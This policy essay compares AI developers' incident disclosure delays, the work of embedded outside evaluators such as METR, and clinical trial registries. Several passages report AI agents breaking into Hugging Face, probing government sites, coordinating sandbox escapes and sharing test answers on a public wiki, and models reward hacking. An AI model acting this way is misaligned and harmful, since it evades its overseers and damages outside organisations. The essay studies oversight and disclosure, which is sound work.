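Publicity may have hastened OpenAI's pause in training. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing separate incidents on federal websites. OpenAI said it paused because of the gap in its controls, and the timing alone does not show how much the bad press contributed.

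OpenAI had promised to resume training only once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tried harder to break the system. Outsiders knew these conditions, but the fuller account appeared 22 days after training restarted. This was the more important delay, because experts could have objected while the models were still idle if OpenAI had published its evidence during the pause.

OpenAI was nevertheless more open than it had been about its first pause. That pause began in July and lasted two weeks, but OpenAI announced it only on 18 August, after it had ended, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*.

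### Longer waits

Outside researchers revealed the incident with the longest known public record. On 4 September they reported that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had posted 18,000 messages on DSEwiki, a German website, over six weeks, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). The agents shared test answers and ideas for escaping their restricted environment. On 19 June, one of them noted that somebody was deleting the pages, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. OpenAI had known for weeks but kept quiet while it dealt with the Hugging Face break-in, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*.

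A private message to the wiki's administrator, who most needed to know, would have been enough. But a company can privately message only the victims it has identified and can reach, and Anthropic was still trying to contact the third organisation when it published. A public notice can also reach victims the company has missed.

Anthropic waited longer to describe a problem that affected nobody outside the company. In February, it noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to collect rewards without doing its tasks properly, so it discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. Anthropic reported this on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In April, the company also froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of the tasks.

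Other developers might have learned from this in the spring. Anthropic later deliberately trained a model on 80 faulty tasks, and in simulations the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. OpenAI found that training had rewarded increasingly complex cheating in a run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face break-in. But OpenAI had known about this kind of cheating for a decade, so a warning from Anthropic might have changed little.

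Two further cases lack the dates needed to measure the wait. Claude Mythos Preview escaped from a restricted environment in a test in which it was told to try, then posted details online of what it had done (Tech Newsday, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing*, 2026). On 20 July, OpenAI described an internal model that kept looking for ways to act outside its restricted environment. According to Tarre's *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (2026), the company had suspended staff access to the model and then restored it in limited form.

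### The latencies and the legal deadlines

All dates are in 2026. Where a source gives only a month, the table shows the shortest and longest possible wait.

| Incident | Happened | Company noticed | Affected parties or governments told | Public learned | Event to public | Noticing to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Alert 19 July; connection made 20 July | Hugging Face, 20 July; governments unknown | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI | 5 days; 10 days to learn whose models | 1 day after making the connection |
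| Agents' messages on OpenAI's server | From 12 May | Late May | Software maker told of a flaw, 6 July | 5 August at the earliest | At least 85 days | About 10 weeks or more |
| Anthropic's three incidents | From April | 24 July | Three organisations, 27 July; governments unknown | 30 July | 91–120 days for the earliest | 6 days |
| Messages on DSEwiki | Six weeks, including 19 June | Unknown | Unknown | 4 September, from researchers | At least 77 days | Weeks |
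| Agents on US government websites | Summer | Unknown | Agencies, date unknown | 25 September | Unknown | Unknown |
| Internet access during OpenAI training | 20 September | Within 15 minutes | Unknown | By 26 September | At most 6 days | At most 6 days |
| Mythos Preview training rolled back | February | February | No outside party affected | 31 August | 184–211 days | About 6 to 7 months |
| Mythos Preview's escape in a test | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 7 April | Unknown | Unknown |
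| OpenAI's internal model | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 20 July | Unknown | Unknown |

The state deadlines for confidential incident reports, 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, would not apply to many of the incidents in the table, but they are not unrealistic as a standard for public notice. OpenAI beat both deadlines after it connected its agents to Hugging Face. Anthropic took six days, which met the 15-day deadline but missed the 72-hour one. OpenAI took at most six days in September, so it also met the 15-day deadline but may have missed the 72-hour one.

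The length of the delay depends heavily on which event it is measured from. OpenAI told the public about Hugging Face one day after making the connection, but 16 days after opening its security incident on 5 July, 24 days after the alert of 27 June, and about eight weeks after a team first saw agents reach the internet. A deadline that runs from when a company understands an incident gives more time to companies that investigate slowly. Starting it at the first serious alert would remove that advantage, but companies would have to publish before they knew much.

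### Why companies wait, and what they could say first

Early accounts are often wrong. In its first notice, OpenAI (2026) mentioned a "pre-release model", and a week later it explained that this was a research prototype, not a coming product. Hugging Face also revised its account. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, it added a detailed reconstruction on 27 July, later corrected the stated length of the attack, and on 30 July corrected its statements about third parties.

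Companies also need time for repairs. OpenAI reported a flaw in the server software to its maker on 6 July, and describing the flaw publicly before the maker fixed it would have helped criminals attack the software's other users. Victims have a good claim to hear first, so that they can secure their systems before others try to exploit the same weakness. Anthropic told the victims in its case three days before the public, and withheld most of the transcripts to protect them.

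These are strong reasons to delay the details, but not to say nothing. In its short notice of 16 July, Hugging Face described the kind of attack, what it had repaired, what it was still assessing and what users should do, and admitted that it did not know which model was involved. Dubach thinks this was the right level of certainty for a first notice, and there is no sign that the later corrections hurt anyone.

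OpenAI also disclosed its findings in stages. It published preliminary findings on 21 July, updates on 28 and 29 July, and a 37-page report on 26 August, 36 days after the first notice. In September it again gave a short account within days and a longer one about a month later. A rule requiring a brief notice within 72 hours and a full report within 60 days would have meant an earlier first notice in some of these cases, but not a faster investigation. The brief notice would need to include little more than the date, whether the activity had stopped, whether it had reached anyone else's systems, and what other developers should check.

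The number of incidents is a harder problem. OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in September, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. They ranged widely in severity, some came from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, and most had caused no known harm. Nobody would read tens of thousands of notices. Companies could publish an individual notice when a model reaches an outsider's systems or forces the company to stop a run, and report the rest as rates. Anthropic already does some of this, reporting in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that the model tried to escape in 1.5% of runs of a test that it could not solve any other way. OpenAI is working on a framework for disclosing such incidents, according to TechRadar. A company that sets its own threshold for individual notices could still set it to exclude embarrassing cases.

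### Incidents that nobody outside can count

The known cases are a selected sample, because people heard about them only when a victim noticed, researchers found the traces, or a company decided to publish. Other incidents leave no public record, and Mills reports that many of the cases under investigation had not become public.

The table omits incidents that companies have not yet disclosed or never will, so an average of its waiting times would be meaningless, and probably too short. For example, an incident from last summer that a company will disclose in 2027 is not in the table yet. The cluster of disclosures after July also does not prove that incidents became more common, since companies had started to look for them. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* similarly says that two companies' disclosures in nine days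 do not establish an industry pattern.

Comparisons between companies are just as unreliable. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs and published three incidents, so it looks worse than a developer that never searched. Officials could correct for this if every developer had to report how many runs it checked and what it found.

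## Outside evaluators inside the companies

The main alternative to publishing information directly is to let outsiders see nearly everything and publish what they can. Advocates call them embedded evaluators. They come from another organisation but have continuing access to a company's systems and staff, much as an employee would. Similarly, in clinical trials, an independent committee monitors interim results that nobody else may see.

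An embedded evaluator could settle some questions about a training run without revealing anything about methods. Someone who had seen Anthropic's schedule could have confirmed that the company delayed its next pretraining run by six weeks. They could also announce the day a model finishes training, so that everyone would know when the company's promised 14-day wait begins.

### What Anthropic promised

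In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) made embedded evaluators the first of three steps towards slower AI development. They would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment. He wanted them to examine the training process as well as finished models, so that they could find faults before there is a product to test. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei asked governments to require it of other frontier developers. He cited the precedent of banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

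Amodei reported in his November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that embedded evaluators had begun working with Anthropic. He also proposed requiring them by law, along with risk assessments, audits and speed limits on self-improving AI. The White House Accord also calls for outside evaluators, but they report to the company's board.

METR has done much of the published work of this kind. In October, it proposed assessing unreleased models openly, to better inform the public about the risk that developers lose control of their AI. Its terms for such work let a company remove non-public information from a report. In return, METR may tell readers that the company did so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material.

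### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR reviews them with access to material that the public doesn't get. In May, METR (2026) examined the company's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR accepted the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The company had relied on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse to show much, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed only because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including results from METR's own tests.

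In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed a different claim, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. They judged that the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

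That last finding is useful even to people who will never see the examples, because it tells them which way the public version misleads. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions after Anthropic commented.

The public and private versions also differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In August, the company said publicly that the effect was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

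The distinction matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at about that point. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold, based on what it expected from future models. It had already warned investors that it might do so imminently, so METR's influence on the decision is unclear.

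### The assessment of research acceleration

METR carried out that review as part of a larger investigation into whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and whether AI was the reason. It worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It interviewed about 15 employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, metrics from pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute, staff numbers and forecasts for a future model. It did not request or receive access to the unreleased models themselves.

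Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The benchmark evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.

| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2; neither 1.3 nor 3 would be surprising |
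| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 |

The confidence interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A reader with only the benchmark figures could therefore reasonably believe that progress had hardly accelerated. METR is more confident, partly because it has evidence that it could not publish.

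METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. If the pace doubled from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without AI would have been about 1.2. In interviews, one researcher described trying far more ideas because AI had made experiments quicker to set up, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Staff estimated on average in informal polls that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa rightly distinguishes this from how fast the whole company moves, since a quick experiment may still have to wait for a training run, or may produce nothing useful.

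Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the missing parts include the analysis of possible bottlenecks. This gap is serious because one of METR's most alarming conclusions is that nothing obvious would stop further acceleration over the next year. METR also reports that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to read it. Other experts, who might have interpreted it differently, can't see it.

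METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

### How far the internal models were ahead

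The November data don't give a single figure for the gap in ability between Anthropic's internal and public models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, Model 2. Model 2 was slightly more capable than Mythos 5 overall, though weaker in some areas, so the gap in July was modest.

The gap had a larger effect on what outsiders could conclude about the trend. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The scores of newer internal models make that explanation much less plausible. Including them raised the estimated rate of progress from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the old rate. Over a year, that difference equals about ten weeks of progress at the old rate.

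METR dated each model from the day most employees could use it, which puts unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. These dates also show that when progress speeds up, the public falls further behind during the same disclosure delay. At 1.9 times the old pace, the 42 days that the public waited for Claude Mythos Preview's system card would bring as much progress as about 80 days did before.

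### What outside access added to the incident record

METR had more freedom to publish its findings about the break-in at Hugging Face. It described how OpenAI's agents had reasoned and worked together, and reported that about 1,200 had used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. It also published an appendix on its methods. METR left out its prompts and code, as Cotra (2026) acknowledges in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, so readers can follow its reasoning but cannot rerun its analysis. Cotra says such investigations generally fall short of full openness because staff have limited time and must negotiate redactions, but she thinks a careful reader can interpret METR's findings about as well as she can.

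Outside access also uncovered an incident that Anthropic had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts that in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, the company's staff noticed a set that their July search of test runs had overlooked. It contained a fourth case of Claude getting into a real organisation's systems, which had happened in January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

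The public heard about the January incident on 9 September, more than seven months after it happened. METR didn't find it, but having to hand over complete records made the company check whether they were complete. Continuous access might have prompted that check sooner.

### The case for publishing the evidence

Cotra thinks the discussion of evaluators focuses too much on verifying companies' claims. Claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to prove or disprove, and scientists have no settled methods for measuring the risk. She wants evaluators to investigate open questions as scientists do, and to publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible. The public would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but not to get every difficult judgement right.

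Her first reason is that companies need to learn from one another. Before they can agree on safety standards, they must understand each other's practices well enough to try them. Competitors find it socially and legally hard to share details in private, so they mostly learn from published papers and system cards, which are often too general to help.

Cotra also wants scientists outside the industry to take part. They would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone, but they gain much less than company employees from faster progress, and she expects them to favour different trade-offs between safety and speed. Her third reason is that published evidence lets people judge the evaluators. If an evaluator releases only a verdict, nobody can tell whether it investigated well, and a company could hire a friendly evaluator.

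These arguments are convincing for evidence about safety practices, such as how a company trains a model to be honest or monitors its agents. They are less convincing when the evidence also shows how to build better models. A description of what sped up Anthropic's research would help outsiders judge the danger, but it would also help rivals copy the speed-up. The October and November reports fit this pattern. Anthropic removed nothing from a critical review of its safety case, but removed most of the key evidence about the pace of its research.

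### Independence, authority and staff

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

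METR has taken no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers, although it uses a significant amount of free computing credit from the companies. Its published criticism of Anthropic is evidence that it doesn't merely endorse what a friendly company tells it. But readers can't know whether a more distant evaluator would have been harsher.

Gyges's objection about authority is harder to answer. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisors, but Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, and it could decline individual requests during the autumn investigation. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to avoid some disputes with the company, even if it never consciously softens a finding. Amodei's proposal to require embedded evaluators by law would reduce this problem if companies could not choose and dismiss them.

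Two and a half people are very few for a company as large and fast-moving as Anthropic. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes someone, apparently from METR, as saying that independent evaluators and the laboratories' own safety teams feel "woefully under-resourced". Money may no longer be METR's main constraint, since its *Updates* report about $71 million in new commitments over six months. But it still has to find people who can understand frontier research and would rather assess it than do it.

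Every evaluator with deep access gives attackers another place to steal secrets from. In 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used for public models, and attackers later probed its public systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information either time.

### How quickly the public learned

METR published its assessment of research acceleration 85 days after starting work at Anthropic and one week after finishing. Its reviews of the August risk report covered models as of 15 July and appeared 97 and 113 days later, by which time Anthropic had released newer models.

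Such reports are far too slow to warn the victims of an incident or influence a decision about a 90-day training run, partly because of their format. An evaluator already inside the company could publish a two-sentence notice on the day a model crosses a threshold and explain it months later. None of METR's published work has tested this, and Anthropic would have to agree in advance not to spend weeks reviewing the notice.

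### Why a described redaction is better than silence

The case for accepting redactions is that readers at least learn what is missing. For the November assessment, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and marked the redactions that mattered to its conclusions. A reader who doubts the figure of two can see which parts of the argument they would have to take on trust. If Anthropic had published its own account instead, it could have left out the same evidence without telling anyone.

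Such statements are also informative when a company redacts little. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. Readers can reasonably put more weight on that report's public evidence than on the November assessment's.

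People with legal powers can also use the descriptions. A committee that knows a bottleneck analysis exists, for example, can ask for it by name. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if there would have been no report without them. He endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the redacted material.

The defence has a limit, because METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the information they concealed. Even so, the public version was enough to persuade Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

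### What volunteers can and cannot demonstrate

Anthropic gave outsiders months of access to some of its most sensitive data, and there is no public sign that any of it leaked. It also let METR publish unwelcome findings while Anthropic was preparing to go public. Companies can therefore no longer plausibly argue that close outside scrutiny is impossible.

The arrangement is much less certain to work at a company that does not want it. Anthropic's chief executive had already said in September that AI was drastically speeding up progress, and was using this to argue for a slower pace. METR's main finding supported him. A company that insisted it was advancing slowly, or that had hidden a serious incident, would have more to lose from the same investigation and could refuse it.

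The four companies in the spring pilot also volunteered, and xAI was not among them. If the most careless developers are the least likely to volunteer, METR's reports will make the industry look safer than it is. More evidence about the same volunteers would not correct this.

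## Clinical trial registries: who registers, who reports and who is penalised

Medicine has long dealt with organisations that disclose only some of their results. Its main remedy is the trial registry, a public database in which sponsors enter each clinical trial around the time it starts and post the results afterwards. A sponsor is the company, university or agency that initiates and controls a trial. Registries now hold hundreds of thousands of entries, so researchers can measure how often sponsors meet these duties and what happens when they don't.

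### The trials nobody published

A company that runs several trials of a drug can publish only the ones that went well. According to *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005), GlaxoSmithKline suppressed results showing that its antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thoughts in children, and in 2004 it settled a lawsuit over them for $2.5 million. New York's attorney general, who brought the case, alleged that the company had run at least five studies of the drug in children and published one, so doctors who read it had no way to know about the others.

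Reviews cited in *The TrialsTracker* (2016) found that about half of trials went unpublished, and that trials with negative or non-significant results were twice as likely to go unpublished as those with positive results. Suppose researchers run 30 trials of a treatment and half have favourable results. If a third of the favourable trials and two thirds of the unfavourable ones stay unpublished, readers see ten successes and five failures, so the treatment seems to work in two thirds of trials instead of half. A registry shows readers that 15 results are missing and whom to ask for them, though it doesn't supply the results.

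### How registration became normal

The US National Library of Medicine opened ClinicalTrials.gov, now the world's largest trial registry, in February 2000 to help people with serious diseases find trials they could join. A 1997 law already required sponsors to register many such trials, but they often didn't.

The editors of leading medical journals had more success. Their international committee, whose members include *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that from July 2005 its member journals would consider a new trial for publication only if its sponsor had registered it before enrolling the first participant. Trials already under way had until September to register. Deborah Zarin and colleagues at the National Library of Medicine counted 13,153 trials on the registry in May 2005 and 22,714 in October, an increase of 73%.

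Congress added a duty to post results in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA). The duty covers most trials of drugs, biological products and medical devices regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), except for small early ones. These trials account for under 15% of the studies in the registry that began between 2017 and 2023, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* (Califf, Cutler and colleagues, 2025).

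For years, disagreement about which trials the law covered made it hard to say who was breaking it. A regulation called the Final Rule settled most of that disagreement in January 2017. It defined the covered trials using the registry's data fields, and it also required results from trials of products that the FDA had not approved. The first results under the rule were due in January 2018, more than ten years after Congress passed the law.

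### What sponsors enter, and when

Mayo-Wilson, Heyward and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical trial registration and reporting*, set out the main demands of the journals and the law. With the updating rules added, they look like this:

| Stage | Main entries | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Sponsor, treatment, who may take part, planned number of participants, expected dates, and each outcome with its measure and time point; the registry then issues a unique number | Before the first participant enrols (journals); within 21 days afterwards (US law) |
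| During the trial | Whether the trial is recruiting, paused or stopped; changed completion dates | 30 days for the most important changes; at least once a year for the rest |
| After completion | Outcomes, deaths, serious and common side effects, the protocol and the analysis plan | One year after the primary completion date |

The primary completion date is the day the last participant has their final check for the main outcome. Sponsors do not have to post interim results and usually keep them secret, so they disclose in real time only that a trial has started, paused or ended.

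Sponsors can lawfully delay reporting a trial's results. If the trial supports an application to approve a new product or a new use of an existing one, the sponsor can certify this before the deadline and postpone the results for up to two years. It can also request a waiver or an extension for good cause. The certificates appear in the public data, so outsiders can distinguish sponsors that are allowed to wait from those that have ignored the deadline.

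### How many sponsors report

The main American study is *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, by DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (*The Lancet*, 2020). They downloaded the entire registry repeatedly between March 2018 and September 2019 and wrote software to identify the trials the Final Rule covered. They excluded 666 trials with certificates of delay, about 14% of those past the one-year mark, and any trial whose status was unclear. Of the remaining 4,209 trials, 1,722 (40.9%) had reported on time and 2,686 (63.8%) had reported at all.

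The median trial reported 424 days after primary completion, 59 days late. The proportion reporting on time had stopped improving by July 2018, and 1,523 trials had reported no results. Companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities, after adjustment for other differences. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest on-time reporting rate, at 31.4%.

Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues (2018), in *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register*, examined 7,274 trials whose results were due within a year of completion and found results for 49.5%. This includes late results, so the comparable American figure is 63.8%, not 40.9%. National regulators oversee the European rule, and reporting varies widely between countries even though the rule is the same. Among trials run in a single country, *Trends and variation in data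 quality and availability* found results for 53.8% in the United Kingdom, 7.5% in the Netherlands and 4.7% in Norway.

The newest official American figure is from the FDA (2026), which reported in spring that 29.6% of trials very likely to be covered by the reporting rules had no results. King & Spalding's *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov* points out that the agency did not disclose which years it had examined. This makes the figure hard to compare with the 36.2% that DeVito and colleagues found in 2019, or with the figure of about 22% implied by an October 2023 count in Public Citizen's *Outrage of the Month*. Reporting has probably improved since 2019, but roughly a fifth to a third of the required results are still missing.

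### Letters, but no fines

The FDA enforces the law in steps, starting with a pre-notice that warns the sponsor that staff will check the entry again after 30 days. If the sponsor does nothing, the agency can issue a formal notice of noncompliance, which gives the sponsor another 30 days. After that it can seek a fine, which by 2025 could reach $14,724 per study per day, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*.

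The FDA has never fined anyone for breaking the trial reporting rules, though DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in over $4 billion by September 2019. The agency's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on penalties lists eight formal notices since 2021, with no fine against any of them. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) counts 232 pre-notices between 2013 and April 2026. Letters have become a little more common lately. In March the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 sponsors and researchers about over 3,000 trials, and in October it sent noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex Pharma (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

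The few sponsors that get a pre-notice usually respond. Ramachandran, Morten and Ross (2021), in *Strengthening the FDA’s Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements*, used freedom of information requests to obtain every pre-notice up to April 2021. Of the 57 sponsors told that results were missing, more than 90% had supplied the missing information, typically about three weeks after the letter. But almost 3,000 trials lacked results in early 2021, so the FDA had sent letters for roughly one in fifty of them. It had not written to any federal agency.

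These studies had no comparison group, and the FDA chose the cases, so some sponsors might have reported anyway. Still, a three-week response to a letter about overdue results is hard to attribute to chance. In a smaller analysis of 32 cases, *Analyzing Delays and Enforcement Challenges in FDA Clinical Trial Reporting Oversight*, Curtin, Wiltshire and colleagues (2024) found that sponsors complied sooner when the FDA wrote sooner, and responded faster to formal notices than to pre-notices. The researchers' organisation, Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, campaigns for stronger enforcement.

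People disagree about why so many results are missing. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Wicks and Clissold, who write for a blog on FDA law, think most lapses come from missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion about who is responsible. The data fit their explanation fairly well. Sponsors with many trials, which can afford specialist staff, have far better records than small ones, and government agencies have the worst record although they have no commercial reason to hide results. But a company that hid one bad trial and reported its many others would barely affect these averages.

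In 2023 the campaigners petitioned the FDA to send at least 250 pre-notices a year and to start imposing fines. The FDA (2024) refused. It said that no software can reliably identify the covered trials, so staff have to check non-public documents by hand, and that a fine requires evidence, witnesses, a possible hearing and perhaps two appeals. It did begin to publish its pre-notices, which takes little work and causes the recipients some embarrassment.

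Public embarrassment helped push British universities to report more of their drug trial results. In January 2019 the chair of a parliamentary committee wrote to more than fifty universities and public bodies, asking them to post missing results on the EU register by the summer and warning that persistent offenders might have to explain themselves at a public hearing. A public website was already tracking each sponsor's record. *Improving clinical trial transparency at UK universities* (Keestra, Rodgers and colleagues, 2022) found that average reporting across 20 universities rose from 29% in October 2018 to 91% in June 2021.

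The 29% exaggerates the change because it gives a university with one overdue trial as much weight as one with sixty. Across all the trials, the reporting rate rose from 51% (119 of 232) to 93% (737 of 796), which is still remarkable given that no fines were issued. But the universities did not become more open in general. In October 2020, only about 10% of UK universities' trials on the American registry had results there. Nearly all of those trials fell outside the legal reporting requirement, and the committee had not asked about them.

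### What the journals achieved and what the law added

The effects of the journals' rule and the law are easiest to separate in 2005, when registrations jumped but the law did not change. The 1997 law had been in force for years without a comparable effect. Researchers wanted to publish, and editors could reject unregistered trials without gathering evidence or going to court.

The timing of the rule also mattered, because a sponsor has to register a trial before it knows how the trial will turn out. A company that wants the option of publishing a success must therefore put the trial on record, and cannot remove it if the drug fails. If editors had asked for registration only when they received an article, sponsors could have registered only the successful trials.

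But the journals' rule covers only registration. An editor who receives a good article does not check whether the sponsor has posted results from its other trials, and a company with a bad result may not want to publish at all. Posting results therefore depends mainly on the law, and compliance is worse. Among trials funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 2019 and 2022, up to 16 to 18% registered late, while only about half posted results on time, according to figures cited in *Retrieval-enhanced drafting of ClinicalTrials.gov data elements from clinical protocols* (2026). The gap is partly because results take much longer to prepare than a registration form. By then the law also required registration, so the comparison doesn't isolate the journals' effect.

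The journals also sometimes publish trials that were not registered in advance, despite their own rule. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (2025) examined 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. Sponsors had registered 698 of them in advance, and 750 led to a published article, so at least 52 were published without advance registration. Only 500 had results on the registry.

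Neither the journals nor the law guaranteed useful entries. *Trial Publication after Registration in ClinicalTrials.Gov* found that before FDAAA took effect, sponsors filled in nearly all the mandatory fields, but only 66% of trials named a primary outcome, and those outcomes were often vague. Without a precise outcome, readers can't tell whether a sponsor later reported what it had set out to measure.

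### What a register of training runs could copy

Each training run could get a unique number before it starts. Companies name models late, and may never give a public name to a research prototype like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in. A number would let an incident notice, an evaluator's report and a system card refer to the same run, and would keep abandoned runs on record. The rules would have to say what counts as a new run. For example, when Anthropic discarded three days of training and went back to an earlier checkpoint, it would have made sense to keep the number and record the restart. The experience with primary outcomes suggests that important fields, such as the planned compute, the dates and the tests the company will report, should be mandatory and precise.

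A gatekeeper would need to control something that developers want. The European Union could bar a model from its market unless the developer had registered the training run before it began. Government departments could refuse to buy unregistered models, and cloud companies could refuse to rent chips for unregistered runs. A restriction on renting chips would not affect a developer with its own data centres, and a condition on sales would not directly affect a model that stays inside the company. But as with trials, a developer that might want to sell its model would have to register the run before knowing how the model turned out.

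Overdue entries are easy to list once a register contains dates. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* lists overdue American trials and their sponsors, and is updated automatically each week from public data. FDAAA makes this easier by holding sponsors responsible for the accuracy of their entries, so a sponsor cannot excuse a missed deadline by saying it forgot to correct the date. A register of training runs could work the same way if developers had to post, say, a short report within 30 days of the declared end of training. A list of overdue entries could not reveal a missing incident report, because incidents have no due date.

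Such lists also require the facts that determine who must report to be public. DeVito and colleagues had to leave out trials whose legal status depended on confidential information. California's confidential summaries on the internal use of AI models are a bigger obstacle, because outsiders cannot see whether a company has filed anything. The state could publish the date of each filing but keep the contents secret, so that anyone could see who was late.

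The lesson for enforcement is to send letters early and to everyone who is overdue. There is no evidence on whether fines work, because the FDA has never imposed one, and its letters may work partly because sponsors believe it could. The fines FDAAA allows would matter little to a frontier developer. The 2025 maximum of $14,724 a day comes to about $1.3 million over a 90-day training run, whereas a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Barring a model from the market would be a much stronger penalty.

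### Where the comparison fails

Trial registries deal with thousands of sponsors, while only a few companies train frontier models. One official could check every entry, so the FDA's complaint about the work of identifying covered trials would hardly apply. But while an editor loses little by rejecting an article, because hundreds of others are waiting, a government that kept one of the few leading models off its market would anger the model's customers and might set back its own economy, and the developer would know this.

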